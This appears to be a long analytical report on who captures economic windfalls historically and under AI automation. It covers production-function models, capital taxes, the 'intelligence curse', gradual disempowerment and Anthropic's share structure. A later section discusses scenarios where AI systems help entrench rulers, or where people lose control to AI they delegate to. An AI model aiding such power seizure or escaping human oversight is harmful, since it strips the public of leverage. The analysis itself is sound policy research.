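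| American AI plans (unfinished) | AI | Private firms | Elected | Yes, so far | Shares or taxes, if any plan passes | No payments yet | Neither |

Except after the Black Death, the gain went first to whoever owned or controlled its source. Among the countries that eventually shared it widely, Britain took the longest. Its workers could not vote, and labour was not scarce. Countries where most adults could vote generally waited less, but their windfalls also came later, when governments already knew how to tax incomes and profits.

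### Violent shocks

Western Europe after the Black Death and the United States in the 1940s fit the theory that sharing gains widely requires a violent shock. Norway's oil taxes, Alaska's dividend and Brazil's minimum wage spread gains without one, and British wages began their long rise in peacetime.

Scheidel's claim is about large falls in inequality, so most of these exceptions weaken it less. Sweden is the difficult case for him, because inequality fell a long way there without a war or revolution in the country itself, only in its neighbours.

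Some shocks, such as the plague of 1630 and the Korean War, did not reduce inequality. The historian Bas van Bavel and the ecologist Marten Scheffer reviewed such disasters in *Historical effects of shocks on inequality* (2021) and concluded that shocks reduced inequality only where ordinary people already had organisation and leverage. English labourers in 1350 could leave for another lord, and American unions had gained legal protection before the Second World War increased their membership.

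Germany between the wars also fits. The top 1%'s share of income rose from 18% in 1914 to 23% in 1917, then fell to about 11% in the 1920s, according to figures cited by Alfani. It rose again after the Nazis took power and shifted bargaining power back to the economic elite. But leverage is easy to find in hindsight wherever inequality fell, so a fair test would have to measure leverage before the shock.

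Archaeologists have looked for the effects of war over a much longer period. The Global Dynamics of Inequality project collected the sizes of more than 53,000 homes at 1,176 sites and calculated a Gini coefficient for each site's homes. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* (McCoy, Birch and colleagues, 2025) compared settlements with and without fortifications. In Southwest Asia, fortified settlements were at first no more unequal than the rest, and perhaps slightly less, but they became more unequal between about 4300 and 2100 BCE.

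Some towns there also had internal walls, which McCoy and colleagues think protected the rich from their neighbours as well as from invaders. Worldwide, fortified settlements were more unequal where a few people held most of the power. This comparison gives little support to the idea that war usually reduces inequality, though it can't show that war caused the inequality, and fortifications are only a rough sign of war.

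### How wealth spread in the twentieth century

The world wars are the best modern evidence for Scheidel's thesis, but Waldenström (2021) argues in *Wealth and History* that they mattered less for wealth than most accounts suggest. The richest 1% in Western countries owned 50% to 70% of private wealth around 1910 and 20% to 30% in the 1970s. Over the same period, the main forms of wealth changed from farm estates and family businesses to homes and pension savings, which far more people owned. Wealth also became more equal in countries that stayed out of the wars.

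Waldenström developed the argument in the book *Richer and More Equal*. A review published by the Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, gives these figures from the book.

| Growth in wealth, 1910–2010 | Richest 1% | Bottom 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 8-fold | 54-fold |
| United States | 16-fold | 26-fold |
| France | 3-fold | 24-fold |
| Britain | Almost none | 80-fold |

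In 1908 Sweden's richest 1% owned nearly four times as much as the bottom 90%. At these growth rates, the richest 1% would have ended the century owning a little over half as much as the bottom 90%, even though their own wealth would have grown eightfold. Most of the change came from ordinary families acquiring wealth, which Waldenström links to better schooling, stronger labour rights and higher earnings.

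The same figures are consistent with a larger role for war than he allows. The richest gained least in Britain and France, which fought both wars from the start, and most in Sweden and the United States, which suffered far less destruction at home. Alfani cites a study finding that the First World War wiped out 59% of the wealth of Britain's 1,500 richest dynasties, compared with 38% of the general population's. In the Second World War, the losses were 26% and 16%. Together, these losses would have cut the dynasties' wealth by about two-fifths relative to everyone else's.

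Alfani also finds only two long declines in Western inequality since about 1300. One followed the Black Death and the other ran from the First World War to the mid-1970s, so both began with a catastrophe.

The recent fall in Sweden's wealth inequality is harder to attribute to catastrophe. *Rising Gaps, Falling Inequality* (Waldenström et al.) reports that between 1999 and 2020 the wealth Gini fell from 0.87 to 0.77 and the top tenth's share fell from 67% to 57%. Pension savings reduced inequality, while business wealth at the top increased it. The absolute wealth gap between the top and the middle still widened. A pension fund may hold shares in the companies that receive a windfall, but a family whose only wealth is its home has no stake in them.

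### Credible threats

Fear of revolt came before Britain's 1832 Reform Act, Sweden's equal suffrage, Oman's schools and Saudi Arabia's spending in 2011. Eibl and Hertog's comparison of oil states suggests this was more than coincidence. But such fear did not motivate Norway's oil taxes, Alaska's dividend or Samsung's bonuses, so sharing does not always require it.

A threat does not guarantee a good result for the people who make it. Britain's rioters of 1830 did not get the vote, and the promises made to England's rebels of 1381 were broken. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) describes past societies that softened the effects of a crisis as "a few rare instances". Successful reforms are also easier to remember than failed threats, so a list of reforms made out of fear will overstate how well threats work.

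Before there were states, the threat came directly from neighbours. The economists Samuel Bowles and Mattia Fochesato argue that early farming communities often resisted anyone who accumulated too much, sometimes with violence. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *How a 5,000-year-old technology, politics, and culture led to modern wealth inequality*, they think this resistance weakened as the first states claimed the sole right to use force, and that large inequalities of wealth then became easier to maintain.

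### The need for labour

Workers shared in the gains when owners competed to hire or keep them, as in England after 1350, Sweden's factories and South Korea's chip plants. Doing essential work was not enough to secure a share for Eastern European peasants and Gulf migrants, because the people they worked for could stop them from leaving. Norwegians, Alaskans and Kuwaiti citizens received oil money even though producing it took hardly any of their labour.

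Still, the need for labour seems to have affected inequality across many societies. *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality* (Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) uses the house-size data to compare two kinds of economy. Where land was plentiful, a family's harvest depended mainly on how many people could work. Where land was scarce, or oxen did much of the work, the harvest depended more on property, which the rich could accumulate and leave to their children.

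The average Gini was 0.239 at 734 sites where labour was the limiting factor and 0.394 at 442 sites where land or other property was. The average was higher at property-limited sites in all seven regions, although Mesoamerica had only one labour-limited site. Many individual sites did not fit the pattern. In Europe, South America and parts of Asia, property-limited sites were less unequal where people governed more collectively.

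Bowles calls the ox and plough "a Neolithic robot" because they displaced labour and enriched their owners. He and Fochesato find that wealth inequality began to rise about 5,000 years ago, thousands of years after farming began, and roughly doubled over the next thousand years. They attribute this partly to the plough.

In *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025) found no such clear jump. They compared house sizes in nine regions during the 2,000 years before and after crops, herding and animal traction each became common. Typical Gini coefficients stayed between 0.2 and 0.3, and none of the three innovations had a statistically robust effect. Some regions had too few sites to rule out a real change.

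The two accounts may be compatible. Bowles and Fochesato think the plough produced lasting inequality only in combination with a state and a change in culture, which could have come long after the plough. If so, a labour-saving technology would make greater inequality possible but not inevitable.

### Public claims on the source

Norway and Alaska fit this explanation best, because the public owned the oil before companies found it. Meidner's defeat in Sweden fits too, because the owners were already strong, as they are in American AI.

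An early public claim on a windfall has not always led to broad sharing. State ownership of oil brought the British much less per barrel than the Norwegians, and it brought most Equatorial Guineans very little. An early claim evidently helps the public only if the public has some control over the government. It isn't essential either, since Sweden shared its gains through income taxes.

Government also appears to have mattered in ancient cities. For *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time* (Feinman, Quequezana and Green, 2025), regional experts rated each society from collective to autocratic. Among sites with at least 50 measured homes, the number of levels in the political hierarchy accounted for 27% of the variation in inequality, and a score that combined hierarchy with autocracy accounted for 42%.

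Their data include 29 leading cities of large, hierarchical states with collective government, such as Athens and Mexico's Teotihuacan. Only two were more unequal than the trend for autocratic cities at the same level of hierarchy. Inequality was greatest where autocrats could control metals, herds or trade routes, which, like oil, produce wealth without a large workforce.

The experts based their ratings partly on architecture, so a palace could count as evidence of autocracy and also raise the Gini as a very large house. This would make autocracy and inequality look more closely linked than they were.

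The same study provides limited evidence on how state collapse affects inequality. Inequality fell in England after Roman rule ended but rose in central Mexico after Teotihuacan declined. The rise may have occurred because Teotihuacan's government had kept inequality down by restraining the rich.

Rising productivity did not always increase inequality. Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (*Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, 2025) divided each region's homes into ten groups by size and measured how much each group grew from one period to the next. Inequality rose when the largest homes grew fastest, but whether they did was unrelated to how much homes grew on average. In Archaic Greece and among the Maya of the Late Preclassic period, homes became both larger and more equal. More productive societies tended to be somewhat more unequal, but productivity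 explained little of the variation in inequality.

### Limits of the comparison

Nine cases are too few to separate four explanations that often apply together. Norway, for example, had several advantages at once, and we cannot tell how much each one mattered. The cases are also well known partly because their outcomes were striking, so a windfall that slowly enriched a few families in an obscure kingdom would be less likely to be included.

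The effects of violent shocks and peaceful reforms are especially hard to separate. A VoxEU column argues that the Second World War encouraged the welfare, union and tax reforms that kept incomes more equal for decades afterwards. If so, the war and the reforms both contributed to that equality.

Evidence from before 1900 is thin and mostly Western. In *The Global History of Inequality*, De Zwart (2019) reviewed Scheidel's book and one by the economist Branko Milanovic, who thinks that schooling, urbanisation and ageing populations can also reduce inequality peacefully. De Zwart criticises both writers for hardly discussing inequality within African and Asian countries and for not considering whether their explanations would hold there. Data on house sizes cover more of the world, but they tend to understate wealth, since a rich family could own several homes or keep its fortune in silver.

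A fall in inequality is also easier to see in historical data than a rise that was prevented. Suppose a new technology would have raised a country's Gini from 0.40 to 0.50, but taxes held it to 0.43. The taxes would have prevented 70% of the increase, but the statistics would show only a rise. Since the 1970s the top 1%'s share of wealth has stayed between 20% and 30% in Europe, by Waldenström's figures, while in the United States it has risen to almost 40%. Without the American comparison, it would be easy to look at Europe's stable share and miss that anything had been achieved.

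## What full automation would do to wages and capital income

Real wages in Britain began to rise in the nineteenth century because mill owners had built more mills, and each mill needed workers. When capital grows faster than the workforce, labour becomes scarcer, so employers bid up wages and the return on each machine falls. Much of the peaceful sharing in Britain and Sweden happened this way, without legislation. Whether AI would spread its gains like this depends on how well the new machines can operate without workers.

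Economists often describe the relationship with this production function:

*Y* = (*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*).

Output *Y* depends on capital *K* and labour *L*, and *a* sets the weight of capital. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*), so a higher *r* means that capital replaces labour more easily. If capital and labour each earn what one more unit of them would add to output, the capital share is

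*aK*^*r* / (*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*).

Suppose *a* is 0.35 and both *K* and *L* start at 1, so owners receive 35% of income. Capital then grows while the number of workers stays the same.

| Amount of capital | Capital share, elasticity 0.5 | Wage, elasticity 0.5 | Capital share, elasticity 2 | Wage, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | | 35% | |
| 10 | 5% | +113% | 63% | +76% |
| 100 | 0.5% | +134% | 84% | +315% |

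If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, a tenfold increase in capital cuts owners' total income by 79%, because most of the extra capital is useless without more workers to operate it. If the elasticity is 2, their income grows more than fivefold. Wages rise in both cases, although workers' share of income shrinks in the second.

### When a machine can do a worker's job

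More capital never lowers the wage in this formula. Even if capital and labour were perfect substitutes, the wage would stay the same. But wages can fall when a machine competes for the same jobs and keeps getting cheaper. If software can handle a customer's call for 50 cents, employers have little reason to pay a person more than that. If the software's price drops to 5 cents, the value of the person's work on that call also drops to 5 cents.

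*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* builds its model on this link. In the model, replaceable workers earn no more than the price of the AI that does their job. Ordinary firms and AI developers both bid for complementary workers, such as engineers, who can work for either. Pay rises in line with output for nurses and others who neither build AI nor compete with it.

The table below shows a simple version of the model that leaves out the nurses. The two remaining groups are the same size and start on equal pay, and only complementary workers build AI. AI's productivity is 1 when firms begin to use it. The last two columns give the tax on complementary workers' pay that would meet each goal if all the revenue went to replaceable workers.

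| AI productivity | Output | Replaceable workers' pay | Complementary workers' pay | Tax to restore replaceable workers' old pay | Tax to make pay equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +6% | −29% | +41% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | +25% | −50% | +100% | 25% | 38% |
| 16 | +113% | −75% | +300% | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | +405% | −90% | +900% | 9% | 50% |

A government that promises only to prevent losses needs its highest tax rate fairly early, when replaceable workers have already lost a lot but the economy has not grown much. It can cut the rate later, whereas equal sharing requires a tax that keeps rising.

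Retraining helps the people who receive it but does not narrow the pay gap between the two kinds of job. More engineers would make AI cheaper to build, which would lower both engineers' and replaceable workers' pay. In Latin America, by contrast, an increase in educated workers probably helped to narrow pay gaps. If replaceable workers can also help to build AI, their pay eventually stops falling and rises with output again.

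A monopoly over AI would charge more for it than competing firms would, so fewer workers would lose their jobs to it and pay would be less unequal. But output would also be lower, leaving less to share. In the early years, even a heavy tax on the monopoly's profits would raise too little to compensate the people who lose out. Later, a profit tax alone could raise enough.

Under competition, all income in this model goes to workers of one kind or another. The model therefore describes an economy in which AI still requires human labor, and we can learn little from it about one in which machines can also do the engineers' work.

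### Why Piketty might be right about the future

Full automation means that machines can do every economically valuable task without human labour. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, connects it to Thomas Piketty's 2013 book on inequality, which argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or another shock interrupts the process. Piketty's argument is close to Scheidel's view of history.

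Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital has tended to lower its own return and raise wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour rather than machinery, which suggests that labour was scarcer.

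If robots could do all the work, they would remain useful however many there were, and capital's share of income would approach 100%. Growth in capital helped to end Engels' pause, but it would then no longer raise workers' share of income.

Who owns the capital would matter far more than it does today. The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their homes, which do not become more productive when robots improve.

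Company shares would gain much more, and the Gini for their ownership is probably above 0.9. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by American households, and the bottom half own 1%. If everybody lived only on dividends from these shares, the average household in the top 1% would receive 2,700 times as much as the average household in the bottom half. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini could reach about 0.95. The highest they found for any country was 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

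Small differences in behaviour would then compound. Suppose two families start with equal wealth. One earns 12% a year and saves nine-tenths of it, while the other earns 8% and saves half. After 30 years the first family is almost seven times as rich as the second. Under full automation, the second family's children could not catch up through well-paid work, as they could today.

Private markets could widen the difference in returns. Companies not listed on a stock exchange held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Much of their value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess, so large investors with expert staff have an advantage. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public weakens this argument a little, but ordinary investors will be able to buy in only after its early backers have made most of their gains.

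Nordhaus found that innovators kept about 2% of the value they created, but this offers little reassurance here because it covers only inventors' profits. Trammell and Patel are worried about the income of everyone who owns machines, data centres and other capital.

Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster, because they could import equipment and methods that made their plentiful workers more productive. If production no longer requires workers, income per person will depend mostly on how much capital a country already has. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

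### Who would pay a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive, global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. About half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to spend before they died, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other capital taxes do.

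The tax would have to be global because owners can invest elsewhere, and higher returns would let them shift their capital faster. Someone with equal investments in two countries who earns 5% a year and puts all new investment into the low-tax country would need a little over eight years to have twice as much there as in the other. At a return of 100%, it would take less than a year. Robot factories could also move to places without skilled workers, or perhaps to international waters. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, and by more than a similar tax does today, because saving would drive growth directly.

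In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts both the forecast and the remedy. He finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but argues that it can approach 100% only if owners keep accumulating capital forever. They will do so only if the return always covers wear, obsolescence and their preference for spending money now.

In the earlier example, a small difference in the return owners require can greatly change the capital share. With an elasticity of 2, the yearly return on capital starts at 35% and falls towards 12.25% as capital grows. If owners require 12%, they never stop investing, and the capital share approaches 100%. If they require 15%, they stop when capital reaches 68 times its starting level, and the capital share settles at 82%. Albrecht thinks AI equipment could lose 30% of its value a year because better models keep replacing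 it, which would raise the required return to about 33%.

Faster progress could also raise what each machine earns, which might offset the losses from obsolescence. And a capital share of 80% would affect inequality nearly as dramatically as one of 100%. Albrecht's objection to the tax is more serious. If savers insist on the same return after tax, they will invest less until the pre-tax return has risen enough to cover the tax, and workers will have fewer machines.

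Suppose owners in the example require 15%, of which 10% covers wear and obsolescence and 5% is their net return. With a 20% tax on the net return, they need 6.25% before tax to keep 5%. In the long run, the economy has 53% less capital than it would without the tax, and wages are 26% lower. Giving workers all the revenue would replace only about 70% of their lost pay.

This is an extreme case because it assumes savers will not accept even a slightly lower return. Very rich people who cannot spend their incomes might keep saving anyway, and would then bear more of the tax. Albrecht's objection also applies mainly to the transition. Once wages are a tiny part of income, people without capital have little pay to lose and would gain from almost any transfer.

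Norway lets oil companies deduct their investments, so its 78% tax falls mainly on profits above the normal return. A tax designed the same way could collect above-normal profits from scarce chips or a dominant AI model without discouraging much investment. It would raise little if competition reduced those profits to normal.

### Human work, falling prices and plenty

Trammell and Patel do not predict that all work will end. People might still pay for human athletes, waiters or carers, and those workers might earn a lot. Labour's share of income could therefore collapse without making workers poor. If such services took only 5% of all income in an economy 20 times as large as today's, the total paid for human work would equal all of today's output, nearly twice the share that American businesses now pay their workers.

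This depends on customers wanting a human. Albrecht points out that labour becomes worthless only if people have no comparative advantage in anything, meaning they are equally far behind machines at every task. But comparative advantage guarantees only that some exchange is worthwhile, and the pay may be too low to live on. If a machine can do a day's accounting for $5, a human accountant may still find work, but only at $5 a day.

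In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, discusses the investor Garry Tan's reply that open markets would serve people better than redistribution. Competition would certainly pass on much of the gain through lower prices, as it did with cloth and computers. But as Mowshowitz objects, someone with no wage, savings or benefits cannot buy food at any price.

Zvi is much less concerned about relative shares. He asks why anyone with a comfortable life should care that somebody else owns a galaxy. In an economy 50 times as large as today's, a 2% tax could give everyone today's average income. This is a strong reply to the fear of mass poverty under full automation, if governments can collect the tax.

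But abundance would not end competition for things nobody can make more of. Trammell and Patel give the example of a beautiful beach, which would go to whoever could pay the most. Zvi also accepts that great wealth can turn into power, which he considers a better reason to worry about inequality than the gap itself.

The economist Tom Holden, whose reply Zvi summarises, would tax consumption instead of capital. People who reinvest their profits would pay nothing until they spent them, so a constant tax need not discourage saving. The tax would narrow differences in living standards but leave in place the concentrated ownership that Trammell and Patel want to avoid.

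Zvi thinks the whole debate takes too much for granted in assuming that people will go on owning the machines and that governments will protect their property, even when AI is far more capable than humans.

### Comparing the remedies

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares these and other remedies in one model where output requires physical capital and thinking. If people remain essential for at least some of the thinking, their scarcity eventually limits growth, and labour keeps a substantial share of income. If AI can do all of it, growth is limited instead by physical equipment such as computers and robots, and the owners of that equipment receive nearly all income.

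| Policy | Effect on unequal ownership | Effect on unequal income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Capital tax, paid out as basic income | None | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build computers and robots, paid out as basic income | None | Lower |
| Energy, land or consumption tax, paid out as basic income | None | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on the use of AI software, paid out as basic income | None | No lasting effect |

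Universal basic capital gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. The payments grow automatically with the capital stock. People must not be able to sell or accumulate these rights, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

A basic income needs a rule that makes it keep pace with national income. If it started at 20% of national income and grew 2% a year while the economy grew 10%, it would be worth less than 5% of national income after 20 years. Owners of capital would have good reason to lobby for such slow growth. Alaska's dividend shrank even though the law set a formula for it.

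A software tax does poorly even though AI software would be doing the work. Once software can be copied onto any available machine, it becomes abundant and cheap, while the machines remain scarce. Events in 2026 fit this so far. SK hynix made enormous profits from memory chips, while Anthropic made an operating loss. A tax on software could still reduce inequality in the short run, when AI companies may have few competitors.

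The survey also favours consumption taxes during the transition, citing work by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. These taxes could fail later if AI systems used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. The model ranks policies without estimating how much each would reduce growth, so it cannot settle Albrecht's disagreement with Trammell and Patel.

### Pay and the labour share in 2026

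American workers' share of business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the previous year, output per hour rose 2.4% and hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation. On the Commerce Department's broader measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income, according to Main Street Independent.

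These figures resemble the case in which capital replaces labour fairly easily and wages rise but fall behind. They are weak evidence that AI is the cause, because most of the decline in the business labour share from its 1960 peak came before companies used modern AI widely. According to Phillips, the share has been between about 54% and 57% for most of the period since 2010.

Productivity does not yet show a large windfall either. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 2.2% since 1947. Growth reached an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures vary too much for one to establish a trend.

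In November, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that AI had displaced relatively few workers and had increased demand for some, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also saw signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. Those workers' pay and hiring may give an earlier warning than the national labour share, because averages can hide the collapse of one occupation, as they did with Britain's handloom weavers.

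## How much power the owners of AI would have over the division

British mill owners and American carmakers shared some of their gains because they could not produce anything without workers. If the owners of AI could produce without workers, something else would have to make them share. Every tax or payment that economists propose for full automation needs a government able and willing to enforce it.

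The owners of AI companies decide what their companies charge, pay and donate. The people who run the state can tax, restrict or seize those companies. Ordinary people could lose out to either group.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named this danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse in oil states. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. States and companies invest in ordinary people because people earn them money, and because people can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting.
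2. Once AI does most work better and more cheaply, the money comes from AI instead.
3. AI surveillance and cheap drones also make a successful revolt much less likely.
4. Therefore, unless voters can still control them, powerful people will stop paying for wages, schools and welfare, and most other people will have no way to support themselves.

The second premise is hard to dispute if full automation arrives. But losing one reason to spend money on people doesn't remove the others. Norway's government would have plenty of oil money even if it neglected its schools, and it still pays for good ones because voters want them. Drago and Laine accept Norway as an exception, though they doubt many countries could copy it. Their argument is therefore strongest for autocracies, while the outcome in a democracy depends on whether elections keep working.

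A possible warning sign is a rise in the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. In 2022 that share was 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If it rose towards the share that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would depend much less on their citizens' work.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose power without anybody planning it. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and markets cannot run without people. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even an autocrat needs most people to go along with the regime. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more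 than elections and is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

Ordinary people could lose their influence through a series of steps that each look sensible. Companies that replace their staff with AI would outcompete those that don't, and would use some of the profit to lobby for laws that suit them. The government would come to depend on taxes on AI profits, so it would have less reason to care whether its citizens are content or well represented. In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably, perhaps on a basic income, but decide very little. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. The owners could lose control too, if they end up delegating decisions to AI systems they can no longer follow.

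Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, is also pessimistic about democracy. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only the last two hundred. Garfinkel draws on Acemoglu and Robinson to explain why it spread with industry. Industrial elites had less to fear from elections than landowners did, because voters can divide up an estate more easily than a factory, and because factory owners gain from public schools. Refusing elections also became riskier, since cities, mass armies and long supply chains made unrest more dangerous. Automation would reverse much of this. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, owners would no longer gain from schooling, and a large class of people living on benefits might demand far more from the rich.

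Two centuries of democracy are a single episode, which is little evidence of how long such episodes last. Garfinkel also admits that theories of democratisation are hard to confirm. The economic theory is better at explaining why elites grant the vote than at showing whether they could later take it away. The political scientist Boix points out that industrialisation helped to create mass politics partly by changing where people lived and raising their living standards, and automation would not necessarily undo either change.

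According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios also assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. But people who noticed what was happening might interrupt AI's advance while they still could.

### What people could still use as leverage

A strike costs an owner whatever the strikers would have produced, minus whatever the owner can produce without them. If machines could have kept nine-tenths of Samsung's chip production going, the strike that its union leader estimated would cost 18 trillion won would have cost only 1.8 trillion. The few people whom machines could not replace might become more powerful for a while, as Iran's oil workers were in 1978, but they would not necessarily bargain for anyone else. Workers could preserve some of their power by bargaining, while they still can, for shares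 or legal rights that do not depend on their jobs, unlike SK hynix's profit-sharing deal, which covers only the company's staff.

Companies' need for customers would protect people less than it might seem, even though consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output. If a company gives people 100 and they spend it all on its products, which cost 60 to make, the company gets its 100 back but is out the 60 it spent making them. It would have been better off keeping the money. Owners could instead sell to each other and to governments, or use their machines to build more data centres. People keep their buying power only if they have income from somewhere else, such as a public fund or shares of their own.

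Votes do not depend on having a job, so automation would not weaken them directly. But a president who loses an election usually has to leave because officials, judges and soldiers will not obey him if he stays. If AI systems did their jobs and followed the president's orders, he would need far fewer accomplices to remain in office. Keeping people in these posts would help prevent this, as would AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that governments could ask AI companies to make their systems obey the government over the company in a conflict. Although this would protect the state from the companies, it would not protect the public from a government that misused the systems.

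Tax laws let the public collect a share every year without striking or rioting for it. But companies can move their investment abroad, and a government that depends on a few of them may be afraid to raise their taxes. South Korea expects tax from two chipmakers to equal about 15% of its 2027 budget. If five AI companies each paid 12% of a country's taxes, any of them could damage public services by leaving. However, chip factories and data centres are slow to move, which gives governments some time to respond.

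Revolts have often succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on the crowd. Robot soldiers would refuse only if someone had designed them to. Boix notes that new military technologies have repeatedly shifted power between states and citizens. Robot soldiers could cause an unusually large shift. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that no revolt could defeat would have no reason to concede anything. Human soldiers, or firm legal limits on automated ones, would preserve some of the public's leverage.

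### Why democracies might keep sharing

A country that automates under an elected government already has votes, courts and tax laws. Someone would have to abolish or corrupt these, and others would have to let it happen. If several companies and governments each controlled powerful AI, they might block one another from seizing power, as rival groups do now. Astral Codex Ten argues that governments will have many chances to step in before AI owners become too strong, and that voters may turn against "immortal unemployed plutocrats" even if they oppose wealth taxes today.

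Redistribution would also cost owners little in a much larger economy, so even mildly generous owners might agree to it. But a low cost does not guarantee that they would. Vaccinating babies costs very little, yet Equatorial Guinea's reported tuberculosis vaccination rate fell while its government was rich in oil money.

Trammell and Patel add that, as long as democracy lasts, taxing the rich should become easier in some ways. Today, high taxes may discourage people from working hard or starting companies. Once machines do the work and start the companies, governments no longer need to leave the rich a large reward for their effort. Voters may also see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. High taxes would still slow growth and push investment abroad, and owners would have more money to fight them.

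Trammell and Patel also dispute the idea that people lose power when they lose their jobs. They argue that power can come from being necessary for production, but also from being "sufficient for destruction". AI may make dangerous weapons, such as engineered viruses, available to many more people. They hope society could deliberately spread a limited ability to disrupt, enough to win people a say in laws but too little to cause a catastrophe. They compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit.

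This is the least convincing part of the optimistic case. A person who can release a virus can kill millions, including other poor people, and nobody has described a weapon that gives the public a say without that danger. A frightened government might respond with more surveillance rather than more sharing. Any sharing that did result would not be peaceful, because it would be a concession to a credible threat. Milder disruption looks much safer. Residents can block data centres, for example, and American voters used that power in November 2026.

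### How far AI resembles oil

Both sides use oil states as evidence, but oil fields and AI companies differ in ways that matter for who holds power.

Competition among AI companies can pass gains on through lower prices, and it may make it harder for their owners to act together against the public. But it also pushes companies to replace workers, because a company that keeps expensive staff may lose customers. Governments face similar pressure to keep taxes on AI low if a country that taxes it heavily falls behind one that doesn't.

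AI companies can build their next data centres in another country, whereas oil companies have to drill where the oil is. This gives AI owners more bargaining power with a democratic government than oil companies had.

The Gulf monarchs controlled their countries' oil money directly, while the American government must pass laws to get a share of AI profits. That makes sharing harder, as Meidner found in Sweden, but it also means no ruler automatically receives the money. Oil seems to have strengthened autocrats mainly after governments took over the fields or won better contracts in the 1970s. A state that seized its AI companies could share more widely than private owners would, but it would also control the income, the workforce and perhaps the army, and would need its citizens less than any oil state has.

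Rulers who depend on oil money still need people to run their ministries and guard their palaces, and their oil may run out. Owners of fully automated AI would face neither limit. But outside China, most countries with leading AI companies already hold free elections, as Norway and Britain did when they found oil. Both countries kept holding elections, though neither had a fully automated economy or army.

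### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public separate control from ownership almost completely. The company's October 2026 filing describes five classes of stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Four of them matter most for control and income.

| Class and holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
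|---|---|---|
| T, one share held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| F, one share held by the seven founders' company | 50.1% on almost everything else, including the other directors | None |
| A, held by the public, founders and others | At most 49.9% on the same matters | Yes |
| N, held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

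If the board has nine members and the trust chooses five, the founders' single share decides who gets the other four seats, provided the founders agree. A public wealth fund that bought every Class A share would still lose the vote by 50.1 to 49.9. If no majority of founders agrees, their share follows the vote of the Class A holders. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company.

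Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. According to the filing, 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of it. If they gave away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged, they would own about 2% and still have 50.1% of those votes.

According to Anthropic, the trustees hold no equity and receive no share of the profits, so they would not become richer by keeping money from the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangement should help the company serve "the long-term benefit of humanity". The arrangement could make Anthropic more willing to share than a company whose directors answer only to investors. But the public does not elect the trustees and cannot remove them, and the voting rules do not require the company to pay the public anything.

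These rules protect the founders and trustees from other shareholders, but not from the state. Congress could tax Anthropic, restrict its models or pass a law like Sanders's bill that changes who owns it. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami's (2026) headline about the filing, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, lists both founder control and the risk from the Trump administration. As long as the state can overrule them, owners who want to keep most of the gains need to influence politicians too.

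### AI money in the 2026 elections

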